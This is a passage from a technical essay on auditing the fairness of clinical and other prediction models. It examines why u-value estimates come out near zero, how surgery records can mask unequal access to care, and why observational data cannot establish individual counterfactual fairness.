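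| Summary of the six pairs | False negatives: gap | False negatives: u-value | False positives: gap | False positives: u-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.175 | about 0.35 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.33 | about 0.8 | 0.15 | about 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.013 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

The tolerance explains three of the six zeros, because the average gap in false positive rates and both variances are below 0.1.

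It does not explain the other three, and the maximum gap in false negative rates is especially hard to reconcile with zero. At a surgery rate of 18.7%, the test set would include about 45 White women and 46 White men who had surgery. The difference between their true positive rates would have a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.52. That interval is wide, but if the labels were shuffled, the maximum gap would average about 0.17 and reach 0.33 only about once in forty shuffles. If half of the test set had surgery, the shuffled gaps would be even smaller and the u-value would be above 0.8.

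Sampling noise therefore cannot turn the observed gaps into the published result. The third component must have started from different, much smaller gaps.

### Adjustment for covariates

The third component estimates what each group's error rates would be if the group had the same covariates as the whole study population, rather than comparing the error rates in the first table. This adjustment removes any disparity caused by differences in the groups' covariates.

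A difference in how often patients visit doctors could produce the whole gap in true positive rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model finds 90% of the surgery patients who visit often and 30% of those who seldom do, regardless of gender. If 80% of White women who have surgery visit often, the model finds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of them. If only 25% of White men who have surgery visit often, it finds 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 of them. Both results match the published rates. If half of each group visited often, both true positive rates would be 0.60 and the gap would disappear.

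Both results would be correct in this example. The model misses White men more often, and it treats men and women with the same visiting habits alike. The adjusted estimate of zero would help a developer see that the model works badly for patients with sparse records, but it would not help the White men whom the model misses. A later section covers when to adjust for variables that group membership may affect.

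The published details make adjustment a plausible explanation but do not establish it. Visits are a sensible place to look, because the number of days a patient had been in contact with the health system was among the most important predictors in Baxter and colleagues' random forest, a different model trained on the same kind of data. But Souligne and Subbian do not report which covariates differed between the groups, or how the gap changed as they adjusted for each one.

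### An estimator that may ignore the model

Their warning that u-values can approach zero "regardless of model structure" points to a more serious possibility. The article gives no formula for the third component's error rates, but it describes them as derived from imputed outcome probabilities over the observed covariates. One formula that fits this description is

cFNR(a) = Σ (1 − Ŷᵢ) μ(a, Xᵢ) / Σ μ(a, Xᵢ),

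where the sums run over all patients, Ŷᵢ is the prediction that patient i actually received, and μ(a, x) is the estimated probability of surgery for a member of group a with covariates x. The group appears only in μ. If group membership adds nothing to the prediction of surgery once the covariates are known, μ is the same for every group, and so is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model is blatantly unfair, flagging all 100 patients in one group and none of the 100 in another. Twenty people in each group have surgery, and nothing else distinguishes the patients, so μ is 0.2 for everyone. The real false negative rates are 0 and 1, but the formula gives (100 × 0.2) / (200 × 0.2) = 0.5 for both groups, so the u-value is 0. Any other pattern of flags would also produce a gap of zero.

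The obvious fix is to recompute each prediction with the group set to a, replacing Ŷᵢ with Ŷ(a, Xᵢ). The estimated false negative rates in the example would then correctly be 0 and 1. The article's description does not make clear which version the toolkit uses. The article's warning fits the version with fixed predictions, because weak association would not hide this kind of unfairness if the component recomputed them.

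The relevant association between group and surgery is the one that remains after adjusting for the covariates. If the two were strongly associated overall but not within levels of the covariates, the fixed-prediction formula would still return zero. They could also be associated within levels of the covariates but not overall. An auditor therefore can't establish whether the u-value is informative just by comparing the two groups' overall surgery rates.

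This also clarifies the phrase "limited identifiability". If the formula above is the right one and the outcome model is correct, the estimate has a single value, zero, and more patients would only make it more precise. But this value depends on how surgery relates to group membership in the records, while an auditor wants to know about the predictions.

### Bleeding and stroke

Shortly afterwards, Souligne and Subbian (2026) applied the toolkit to two more prediction tasks in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, again using All of Us records and a tolerance of 0.1. The near-zero pattern recurred in one task but only partly in the other.

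The first task was to predict bleeding within 90 days among people taking selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressants. Of 12,850 participants, 667 (5.2%) had a bleeding event. The audit covered four drugs separately and together, with two kinds of model that combine many decision trees, LightGBM and random forests. Every u-value for false positives was zero. For false negatives, the u-values of the average gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, and those of the maximum gap were considerably higher for every cohort except sertraline.

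The u-values for false positives were zero because bleeding was rare. The models seldom predicted it, so false positive rates were very low in every group. When every rate is below 0.1, no two can differ by more than 0.1, so the u-value has to be zero. Souligne and Subbian note that low prevalence limits what false positive rates can show.

The positive u-values deserve more concern than the authors give them. They call the values "modest" and conclude that most disparities were comparable to those expected under random group membership. But any u-value above zero means that the estimated gap exceeded the tolerance, and none of these averages would pass the test that Wastvedt and colleagues designed. The problem may not be small even where the u-value is only 0.14, because noise lowers such u-values.

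The estimates were very noisy. The combined cohort included 183 Asian participants, about ten of whom would have had a bleeding event at the overall rate, and the confidence intervals for the groups' false negative rates overlapped widely. Souligne and Subbian take the overlap as a sign that the groups are not statistically distinct, but it also means that the audit could not rule out large differences.

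The second task was to predict stroke within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The developers of the original model had already tried to make it fairer by tuning it to reduce differences in AUROC between groups and giving each group its own threshold. In the replication, the largest gaps between race-and-gender groups were 0.138 in the share of people flagged, 0.103 in false positive rates and 0.094 in true positive rates. All the summary u-values approached zero.

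The tolerance can explain these near-zero estimates without a weak association. The gap in true positive rates was within the tolerance. The gap in false positive rates exceeded it by only 0.003, so a shuffle could count against the model only if it produced almost no gap. If the third component's estimates were similar to the observed gaps, the u-values had to be close to zero. A tolerance of 0.05 might have produced larger u-values.

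Both tasks show why an auditor should report the estimated gaps and their intervals alongside the u-values. A zero could come from rare flags in the bleeding task and from the tolerance in the stroke task, while in the glaucoma task it probably came from the estimator. The same research group later returned to the stroke model in *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), where they compared ways of reducing disparities. They judged these by observational measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds, without u-values. Some combinations of methods improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

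### What it means to reassign race

Wastvedt and colleagues' original method shuffles the group labels only to show how large a gap noise can produce. The shuffle moves labels between patients but leaves each patient's medical history, prediction and surgery record unchanged. It can show whether labels and errors are associated, but it doesn't address how a Black patient's life, health or treatment would have differed had the patient been White. Souligne and Subbian's description of the shuffle as a counterfactual in which everyone is randomly assigned to a group is therefore misleading.

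Wastvedt and colleagues had avoided such claims, partly because they thought changing race or gender was the wrong counterfactual for a model that guides treatment.

Treating group membership as the intervention raises another objection, which the philosopher Lily Hu has made against fairness audits in general. Jessica Hullman discusses it in a blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…*. Hu imagines a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school who applies for a job and gets no reply. To find out whether race was the reason, an auditor compares him with a White counterpart. That counterpart could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 to reflect the average gap between Black and White students there, or a 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby. Each choice can lead to a different verdict, and the employer's files don't determine which choice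 is right.

More fundamentally, Hu objects that the first option, changing race and holding everything else fixed, treats race as little more than skin colour. If race is partly a matter of where people live, which schools they attend and how institutions treat them, then changing a person's race while keeping all of that the same does not produce a coherent counterpart. A commenter on Hullman's post worries that, in practice, the more characteristics an auditor holds fixed, the less can count as discrimination. An employer could eventually reject people for their hairstyle, dialect and address and still claim never to have considered race.

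The glaucoma model has 56 such characteristics. How society treats people of a patient's race and gender may have affected that patient's blood pressure, weight, diagnoses and days of contact with doctors. Holding these characteristics fixed leaves those effects out of the comparison. Including them requires a causal model of how race and gender affect each characteristic, and a judgement about which effects are unfair.

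The best reply is to give up the claim about people and keep the one about the model. An auditor can run the model twice on the same record, changing only the group label. The result is meaningful even if no such person could exist, because it shows how the model uses one of its inputs. Another commenter similarly defends the fixed-characteristics question as a question about the employer's intent, not about disparities in general. Souligne and Subbian also fall back on this position when they say that, because group membership is typically immutable, their u-values are diagnostics of a model and not causal effects.

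The reply is sound as far as it goes. In a logistic regression with one covariate, the predicted log-odds of surgery are

b₀ + b₁A + b₂X.

Changing A from 0 to 1 with X fixed changes the log-odds by exactly b₁, whatever one thinks about the nature of race. But if the developer leaves A out of the model, b₁ is zero and the audit will always return zero. The model's predictions may still differ greatly between the two groups because of X.

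Removing protected attributes from a model does not necessarily make its errors more equal across groups. Ravindranath, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, predicted glaucoma surgery for 39,090 patients at seven academic eye centres. Unlike the All of Us data, their records included eye pressure and visual acuity. On the internal test set, models without sex, race and ethnicity classified patients better than models that included them, but were less fair by equalized odds. A model without these attributes would still score zero for unfairness on any test that changes only the attributes. At two outside sites, including the attributes improved classification, while fairness by sex and race varied.

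The reply also holds only if the auditor recomputes the prediction after changing the label. If FairLogue's third component leaves the predictions fixed, its zeros do not describe how the model uses its inputs, so the reply does not apply.

### Equal surgery rates and unequal care

So far, a prediction has counted as correct if it matched whether the patient had surgery. But surgery records reflect access to care as well as need for it, and a weak association between race and surgery may itself result from unequal care.

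Suppose 6% of people in group 1 need surgery and half of those who need it get it, while 4% of people in group 2 need surgery and three quarters of those who need it get it. Nobody has surgery without needing it.

| Per 10,000 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Need surgery | 600 | 400 |
| Have surgery | 300 | 300 |
| Need surgery but go without | 300 | 100 |

The surgery rate is 3% in both groups, so group membership and surgery are not associated. A model that predicts surgery perfectly would flag 300 people in each group. It would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, and its u-value would be zero for any tolerance and any sample size. The same model would miss 50% of the people who need surgery in group 1 and 25% in group 2. If a hospital used the model's flags to decide whom to refer to a specialist, the existing shortfall would continue.

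Greater need raises group 1's surgery rate, poorer access lowers it, and the two effects cancel. The zero association between group and surgery is therefore not due to chance, a bad estimator or a lack of identification, and a better estimate would confirm it.

In their review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) advise against metrics that depend on outcome labels when those labels may encode unequal access to care. They prefer metrics that ignore the labels, such as equal flagging rates. This is reasonable as a general rule, but it would not help here because the flagging rates are also equal. They also discuss conditional statistical parity, which compares flagging rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Comparing people with equal need would reveal the problem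 (50% flagged against 75%), but only if need had been measured.

There is good evidence that both need for glaucoma surgery and access to it differ by race in the United States. Tielsch, Sommer and colleagues found in *Racial Variations in the Prevalence of Primary Open-angle Glaucoma* (1991) that the disease was more common among Black than White residents of Baltimore, with no difference between men and women. *Undertreatment of glaucoma among black americans* (1991) reported that older Black Americans had glaucoma surgery at a rate 45% below what their need would predict. The shortfall ranged from 29% in the Middle Atlantic states to 50% in the South Atlantic states.

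The direction of the disparity depends on whom a study counts. *Racial variations in treatment for glaucoma and cataract among Medicare recipients* used 1991 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and made the comparison in three populations:

| Population | Surgery among Black compared with White beneficiaries |
|---|---|
| All beneficiaries, adjusted for prevalence | half as likely |
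| Users of eye care | 3.2 times as likely, against an expected 4.3 |
| People with diagnosed glaucoma | 1.5 times as likely |

An auditor would see severe undertreatment of Black patients across the whole population, but one who looked only at diagnosed patients would see more surgery among Black patients and might conclude that they had better access. The glaucoma model's cohort includes only diagnosed patients, so its error rates leave out people who never reached an eye doctor.

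More recent studies of diagnosed patients also show more surgery and less routine care among Black patients. Physician's Weekly summarizes a study of 78,526 Medicare beneficiaries with glaucoma, in which Black patients had 8% fewer outpatient visits and 8% fewer visual field tests than White patients, but 14% more surgery. Review Education Group's *Study documents substantial racial disparities in glaucoma* reports data on nearly a million patients from IRIS, an eye-care registry. Black patients in the registry had 1.47 times the White rate of filtering surgery, an operation that drains fluid to lower eye pressure. They also had fewer outpatient visits and tests after adjustment for age and severity.

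Late diagnosis may connect the two findings. The researchers quoted in Review Education Group's *Eye care disparities found in Black and Hispanic glaucoma patients* suggest that less monitoring left Black patients with more advanced disease and therefore a greater need for surgery. They also mention differences in how patients take their medication and how doctors perceive this. *Racial and Gender Disparities for Glaucoma Treatment Rates in Upstate New York* also suggests that the higher surgery rates may reflect delayed treatment. *Impact of Physiological and Psychological Stress on Glaucoma Development and Progression* collects evidence that Black Americans have worse visual fields when they first present and lose vision faster afterward.

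When the outcome is surgery within six months of diagnosis, poor access to early care can raise a group's recorded rate, because patients who reach a doctor late tend to need surgery soon after diagnosis. But poor access to surgery lowers the rate. An auditor cannot tell how well a group is being treated just by seeing that its rate is high, low or no different from other groups' rates.

None of these studies shows that need and access cancel in the glaucoma cohort. In most of the recent data on diagnosed patients, Black patients have more surgery, so the cancellation is at best partial. The evidence also concerns race, whereas the model's largest gap is between White women and White men. Unequal access is still a reason to distrust surgery as a measure of need, but nobody has shown that it caused these near-zero estimates.

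An auditor could answer part of the question with All of Us records. *Deprivation and Health Care Access and Utilization of Participants with Glaucoma* (Salwan, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) analyses 15 indicators of access to and use of care among participants with glaucoma, including whether they delayed care because of the cost. The auditor could compare these indicators between the groups that the model serves well and those it serves badly. Measuring need is harder because it requires eye pressure, visual fields or images of the optic nerve, which were missing or sparse when Baxter and colleagues built the original model. Adjusting the surgery records cannot replace these data.

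## Two groups with identical scores and unknown individual counterfactuals

An auditor may not know whether a model is counterfactually fair, even with unlimited data, no confounding and no gap between two groups. A constructed case isolates this problem.

Suppose a company gives every job applicant a score X and shortlists the top 30%, who score above 0.52. The scores have the same standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) among applicants with A = 0 and applicants with A = 1. Chance alone determines A at birth, so nothing confounds it. The model's prediction is the score, so demographic parity holds exactly.

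Each applicant has two potential scores, X(0) with the attribute set to 0 and X(1) with it set to 1, and the company sees only one of them. Let the two be jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is 1, every applicant would have had the same score in either group. If ρ is lower, the attribute raises some people's scores and lowers others', and the gains and losses balance. For instance, one applicant might have gone to a better school as a member of the other group, and another to a worse one.

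### How much individual results could change

The change in an applicant's score, X(1) − X(0), has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ). A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π), so

E|X(1) − X(0)| = √(2(1 − ρ)) × √(2/π) = 2√((1 − ρ)/π).

The table gives this average for several values of ρ, along with the share of applicants who would move on or off the shortlist if their attribute changed.

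| Correlation ρ | Mean absolute change in score | Applicants whose shortlisting would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 0 | 1.13 | 42% |
| −1 | 1.60 | 60% |

If an applicant in group 0 has a score of 1.5, her score in group 1 would come from a normal distribution with mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². It would average 1.35 at ρ = 0.9 and 0 at ρ = 0, and it would be exactly −1.5 at ρ = −1. Counterfactual fairness requires this distribution to match her actual prediction, which is fixed at 1.5, so it holds only at ρ = 1. Silva used a Gaussian example of this kind to show that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even when nothing confounds the attribute.

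The company cannot determine ρ from its records. They contain X(0) for some applicants and X(1) for others, and both sets of scores are standard normal whatever ρ is. As in the earlier experiment with names on job applications, neither more data nor random assignment would help to determine it.

The shortlist analysis does not require normal distributions. Suppose q% of applicants would make the shortlist under both values of the attribute. Since 30% make it under each value, (30 − q)% would make it only with A = 0, and (30 − q)% only with A = 1. Changing the attribute would therefore change the result for (60 − 2q)% of applicants. Any q from 0 to 30 is consistent with the data, so this share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

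If the two rates differ, the share of people whose result changes must be at least the difference between them. In the hospital example at the start, the model flagged 44% of one group and 20% of the other. Without confounding, changing the attribute would alter the flag for between 24% and 64% of patients. Equal rates lower the minimum to zero but leave the maximum high.

Recorded features can narrow the range if the attribute does not affect them. If such a feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the score in both groups, it accounts for 81% of the score's variance, and this part of the score stays the same when the attribute changes. Even if the remaining 19% were perfectly reversed, ρ would be 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, and the mean absolute change would be at most 0.70. A feature with a correlation of 0.7 is almost no help, since ρ could still be about −0.02. A later section computes bounds from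 real data on criminal defendants.

A low ρ is not necessarily a sign of discrimination, because some of the individual change could be due to luck. An applicant who had lived another life might have taken the test on a worse day, and most people would not call that unfair. But the records do not separate luck from discrimination, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer an estimate of zero.

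### Why an additive model returns zero

Auditors who want a single number have to assume how the two potential scores are related. A common choice is the additive model

X = m(A) + U,

where m(a) is the average score in group a and U stands for everything else about the person. A later section follows a model of this type through data on law school grades. To estimate what an applicant in group a with score x would have scored in group a′, the auditor computes U = x − m(a) and adds the other group's average. The result is x + m(a′) − m(a), so the estimated change is

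m(a′) − m(a)

for every applicant in the group.

The method adds the difference between the group averages to each person's score. In the constructed case both averages are 0, so the estimated change is zero for everyone. This estimate is correct at ρ = 1, but at ρ = −1 the scores actually change by 1.60 on average.

A real sample would produce an estimate close to zero. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of 0.02 and a typical size of about 0.016. The 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.04 on either side, which looks precise, but it accounts only for sampling error in the averages. If ρ were 0, the true mean absolute change would be 1.13, yet a sample ten times larger would bring the estimate even closer to zero.

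The result holds for any kind of prediction model that uses only the score. Such a model receives nearly the same input before and after the supposed change of group, so its prediction hardly changes. An additive audit can still detect a model that takes the attribute itself as an input, because the auditor changes that input directly.

The attribute's association with the model's inputs matters here, not its association with the outcome. This is why the additive model in the car insurance example did not return zero. The glaucoma audit reassigned group labels without changing patients' features, so an additive model cannot explain its zeros.

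An auditor can test part of the additive model, because the model implies that U has the same distribution in both groups. If the scores in group 1 had the same average and a standard deviation of 2, the additive estimate would still be zero, but the unequal spread would show that the model was wrong. The auditor could then switch to a model in which each person keeps their percentile, so a score of 1.5 in group 0 would become 3 in group 1. Neither step helps in the constructed case, because the two distributions are identical, so the additive model passes every test and the percentile model also returns zero.

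An equation like X = A + U assumes that each person has a single U that applies under every value of the attribute A. Silva points out that even experts can overlook how strong this assumption is. A model with a separate U for each value of A, and any correlation ρ between them, would fit the same data equally well.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Plečko and Bareinboim proved that the problem is general. When the attribute affects the outcome through at least one mediator, observational data do not determine its effect on an individual, even if there is no hidden confounding and the auditor knows the complete causal diagram. The data also do not determine the attribute's average effect among people who share the same values of the attribute and the mediators, which is the comparison that counterfactual fairness requires. The exceptions are cases where the diagram contains no path for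 the effect, so the effect must be zero.

Under the same assumptions, the data do determine average effects over broader groups, such as the whole population, everyone with A = 0, or people who share features that the attribute does not affect. In the constructed case, an auditor could correctly report an average effect of zero in both groups.

The proof starts from a person with A = 0 whose mediator W has the observed value w. To work out this person's outcome with A = 1, we need the value W would then have had. The observed w is informative about that value because the same background factors influence both. We therefore need the joint distribution of W(0) and W(1), but we never observe both for the same person. Plečko and Bareinboim draw the actual and counterfactual worlds in a single diagram, where W and its counterfactual version share a hidden cause. They then apply an existing algorithm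 that decides whether data can determine a counterfactual quantity, and the algorithm fails at the pair W(0) and W(1).

Two models that generate the same data but imply different individual effects make the point more concretely. In their example, a startup sets salaries Y based on gender A (1 for men) and performance W, and the background factors U and V are independent standard normal variables:

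Model 1: W = −A + U, Y = A + W + V

Model 2: W = −A + (−1)^A U, Y = A + W + V

Model 2 differs only in reversing the sign of U for men. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this leaves the distribution of men's performance unchanged, so the two models have the same causal diagram and generate the same data.

The models differ on what each woman would earn as a man. In Model 1, her performance would fall by 1 but she would gain a bonus of 1 for being male, so her salary would stay the same. In Model 2, her salary would change by −2U. A woman with U = 0.5 would earn 1 less, and a woman with U = −0.5 would earn 1 more. The mean absolute change would be 1.60. No analysis of the startup's records can show which model is right.

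In Model 1, every employee's counterfactual change really is zero, but the executive who sets the salaries pays men more than women for the same performance. Women perform better, and this exactly offsets the bias. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that a total effect of zero does not rule out direct discrimination, even when the effect is zero for every individual.

One response is to report the average effect and make no claim about individual counterfactuals. Silva describes a critique that supports this policy by the statistician Philip Dawid, who considers many counterfactual assumptions metaphysical because no possible experiment could refute them. I think the policy is reasonable, but it also rules out reporting that individual unfairness is close to zero. Silva shares some of Dawid's distaste for unnecessary counterfactuals but thinks others are useful. He recommends more work on partial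 identification, which would give the auditor a range to report.

### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

The constructed case helps resolve the dispute over whether counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter proved that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They treat the predictor's output as a latent variable, u. Demographic parity makes u independent of the protected attribute, as they require of latent variables. They then define the new prediction as u. Changing the attribute while holding u fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

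For the job applicants, this means treating the score itself as the latent variable. But holding the score fixed when the attribute changes means assuming that each applicant would have had the same score in either group, or ρ = 1.

Rosenblatt and Witter are open about this freedom. They start with only a predictor and say they "can build a causal model of our choice". They also acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is given.

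Silva objects that the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. One can always replace a continuous score with the person's percentile within their own group, and that percentile will be independent of group membership. But this does not imply that a person at the 80th percentile of one group would have been at the 80th percentile of the other.

For an audit, Silva's objection is decisive, because what would have happened to an applicant does not depend on which causal model the auditor chooses. The theorem is correct if "can be modified" includes choosing the causal model, but then it provides no evidence about whether a real predictor is fair. The auditor can still use the earlier result that a real gap rules out counterfactual fairness if nothing confounds the attribute.

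The disagreement matters in practice because developers can produce the constructed case. One simple method that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend puts everyone's predictions on a common scale by subtracting their group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Silva's counterexample uses the same transformation. Suppose raw scores are normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in one group, and mean 40 and standard deviation 8 in the other. After standardization, both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the correlation between each person's two potential scores is still unknown.

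### When group measures do test counterfactual fairness

With further assumptions, group measures can test counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, matched counterfactual fairness to three common group measures under three assumptions. First, nothing confounds the protected attribute. Second, the attribute's association with the outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, only the part of the input it does not affect carries information about the outcome. Third, the data satisfy faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel exactly, so any independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection.

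The right measure then depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | Example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how the outcome is recorded | Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether it is committed | Demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | Socioeconomic status and disease both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
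| The attribute and other features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose it, partly because of their finances and group | Calibration |

Calibration here means that among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in each group.

The laboratory example shows why the measure changes. Suppose wealthier people get tested more readily, so a poorer person who was tested is more likely to have the disease. A counterfactually fair model uses only features that wealth does not affect, but it still flags a larger share of the poorer patients in the data because more of them are ill. Demographic parity fails, even though the model flags richer and poorer patients with the same disease status at equal rates. A gap therefore reveals counterfactual unfairness only if selection into the data did not create it.

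Faithfulness implies that the model is counterfactually fair, as ρ = 1 did earlier. In the constructed case, the attribute and the score are independent. If ρ is below 1, the attribute affects almost everyone's score, and the two are independent only because the gains and losses balance. Faithfulness rules out this balancing, so the attribute must have no effect on the score.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. At the startup, men's bonus had to equal women's performance advantage exactly, and a slight change in either would have produced a pay gap. This argument is good for processes that nobody designed to produce equal results.

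A zero gap between groups is much weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness when a model was trained to satisfy demographic parity, because the training adjusts the model until the gap disappears. Plečko and Bareinboim studied linear causal models with randomly drawn coefficients. They took the most accurate linear predictor that had no gap between groups and separated the direct effect of the attribute from the effects through mediators and through confounding. They proved that the probability of all three effects being zero is itself zero, so in almost every case the gap is zero because nonzero effects cancel out.

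Faithfulness also concerns exact independence, which no finite sample can establish. When an audit finds a small association, faithfulness does not limit how large the individual effects behind it can be.

### Assumptions that fix the individual counterfactual

Another way to get a definite answer is to assume more about how each person's features arise. Plečko and Bareinboim mention monotonicity as one assumption that can be strong enough. For the shortlist, it would mean that moving from group 0 to group 1 could help applicants but never harm them. Under that assumption, if 30% make the shortlist in either case, nobody can have gained from the move, because there would be no losses to offset the gain, so the estimate is again zero.

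Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, show that their method can consistently estimate individual counterfactuals, with one ambiguity. They assume consistency, positivity and ignorability for the effect of the attribute on the mediator. They also assume that the mediator is a single continuous number that depends smoothly on one background factor and either strictly increases or strictly decreases with it.

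Let F_a be the cumulative distribution of the mediator in group a, given the covariates. A person with value x in group a must then have one of two counterfactual values in group a′:

x′ = F_a′⁻¹(F_a(x)) or x′ = F_a′⁻¹(1 − F_a(x)).

Either everyone keeps their rank, or the ranks reverse and the top scorer in one group would be at the bottom of the other. In the constructed case, a score of 1.5 would stay at 1.5 or become −1.5. These cases correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, the extremes of the earlier table. The assumptions exclude every value of ρ in between, but the mean absolute change could still be either 0 or 1.60.

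Ma and colleagues estimate counterfactuals with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates values and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Which of the two solutions it reaches depends on its starting values and the training procedure. They therefore train ten of these networks and penalize the prediction model using the one that makes the model look least fair. This is sensible, but ten runs may not find both solutions.

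If the method found both solutions for the job applicants and enforced fairness strictly, the prediction would have to be the same at 1.5 and −1.5, so the company could no longer distinguish its best applicants from its worst. In practice, the developer can relax the penalty to preserve accuracy, but the model may then be unfair if the ranks reverse.

Ma and colleagues argue that the difference between the two solutions is negligible when the mediator varies little among people with the same group and covariates. They prove that the average difference is at most twice the mediator's standard deviation. For the job applicants, that limit is 2 and the actual difference is 1.60, which is far from negligible. In Ma and colleagues' simulated data, the mediators' noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. Good results on such data are therefore weak evidence for cases where most of the variation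 between people is unexplained.

### Evidence from edited photographs

For images, researchers can generate an approximate counterfactual and see whether the prediction changes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two standard face datasets, CelebA and LFW. Human annotators removed bad edits, which left 230 edited images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The classifiers predicted blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

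The table compares ordinary training with two methods designed to reduce group gaps and one designed to keep predictions the same after an edit. "Changed" is the share of predictions that changed when the apparent sex changed. "Gap" is the largest violation of equalized odds, in percentage points, on the original test images. All figures are averages over four training runs.

| Training method | CelebA: changed | CelebA: gap | LFW: changed | LFW: gap |
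|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Reweighting the training examples | 5.5% | 24.2 | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| Making the groups' internal features similar | 4.6% | 19.0 | 16.1% | 2.2 |
| Matching predictions on original and edited images | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |

Making predictions more consistent across edits did not reduce the group gaps. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is associated with sex in the photographs but is not supposed to change in the edit. A classifier can ignore facial hair and jawlines and still rely on hair length. When they edited hair length in CelebA images, 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions changed, compared with 20.4% for the classifier trained on matched pairs. The association between sex and hair length violates the condition that nothing confounds the protected attribute, so counterfactual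 fairness no longer implies equal error rates.

For interpreting a near-zero gap, it matters more whether smaller group gaps bring more consistent predictions. Jung and colleagues say that methods aimed at group fairness had a minimal impact on counterfactual disparity, and infer that faithfulness does not hold in either dataset. But the impact on CelebA was not minimal, since two of the methods roughly halved both the group gap and the share of changed predictions. The better of the two still left a group gap of 19 points, so the CelebA results cannot show what happens when a model reaches group parity.

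LFW provides a better test. Making the groups' features similar reduced the gap from 7.7 points to 2.2, but the share of predictions that changed after the edit fell only from 18.1% to 16.1%, a difference of about three images out of 144. Editing errors may have caused some of these changes, since annotators found that hair colour and smiles stayed the same in about 94% of their checks, and a classifier should change its prediction if the edit removes a smile. But editing errors are unlikely to explain all the changes, because training on matched pairs reduced the share to 9.2% on the same images.

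## Law school grades and the effect of an unmeasured cause

In the constructed case, nothing confounded the job applicants' scores. This is rarely certain with real data, and an unmeasured cause could explain a well-known near-zero estimate of counterfactual unfairness by sex among American law students.

### Predicting first-year grades

Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools to try to predict first-year grades in a way that was counterfactually fair by race and sex. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score and average first-year grade. The researchers believed that race and sex affect all three academic measures, so a fair predictor could not use the GPA or LSAT score directly. They built two causal models to extract the part of these scores that race and sex do not affect.

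In one model, all three measures depend on race, sex and the student's unobserved level of knowledge, K. K is independent of race and sex, and the remaining noise in each measure is independent of everything else. A predictor called Fair K uses only an estimate of K.

The other model is additive, like the one applied to the job applicants' scores:

GPA = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε_G

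LSAT = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε_L

The errors ε_G and ε_L replace U. They must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with each other, as they would be if some students are good at both college work and tests. The Fair Add predictor estimates the two errors as regression residuals and uses them instead of the scores.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
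|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than those of the full one.

Kusner and colleagues tested how unfair the other two predictors were by treating the knowledge model as true, simulating students with their original and changed attributes, and comparing the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race clearly shifted the full predictor's distribution and shifted the unaware predictor's somewhat less, while changing sex hardly shifted either.

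They attribute the result for sex to a very weak causal link between sex and the two scores. The fitted weights for GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and both weights for the LSAT were printed as 1.1. (The LSAT equation is exponential, so two weights that round to 1.1 could still imply expected scores almost 10% apart, but the overlapping distributions support the explanation.)

The estimate is therefore near zero because men and women in the survey had similar scores. It is correct only if K is independent of sex among these students. If some unrecorded advantage were more common among the women, their sex could still put them at a disadvantage despite the similar scores.

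### Correlated errors

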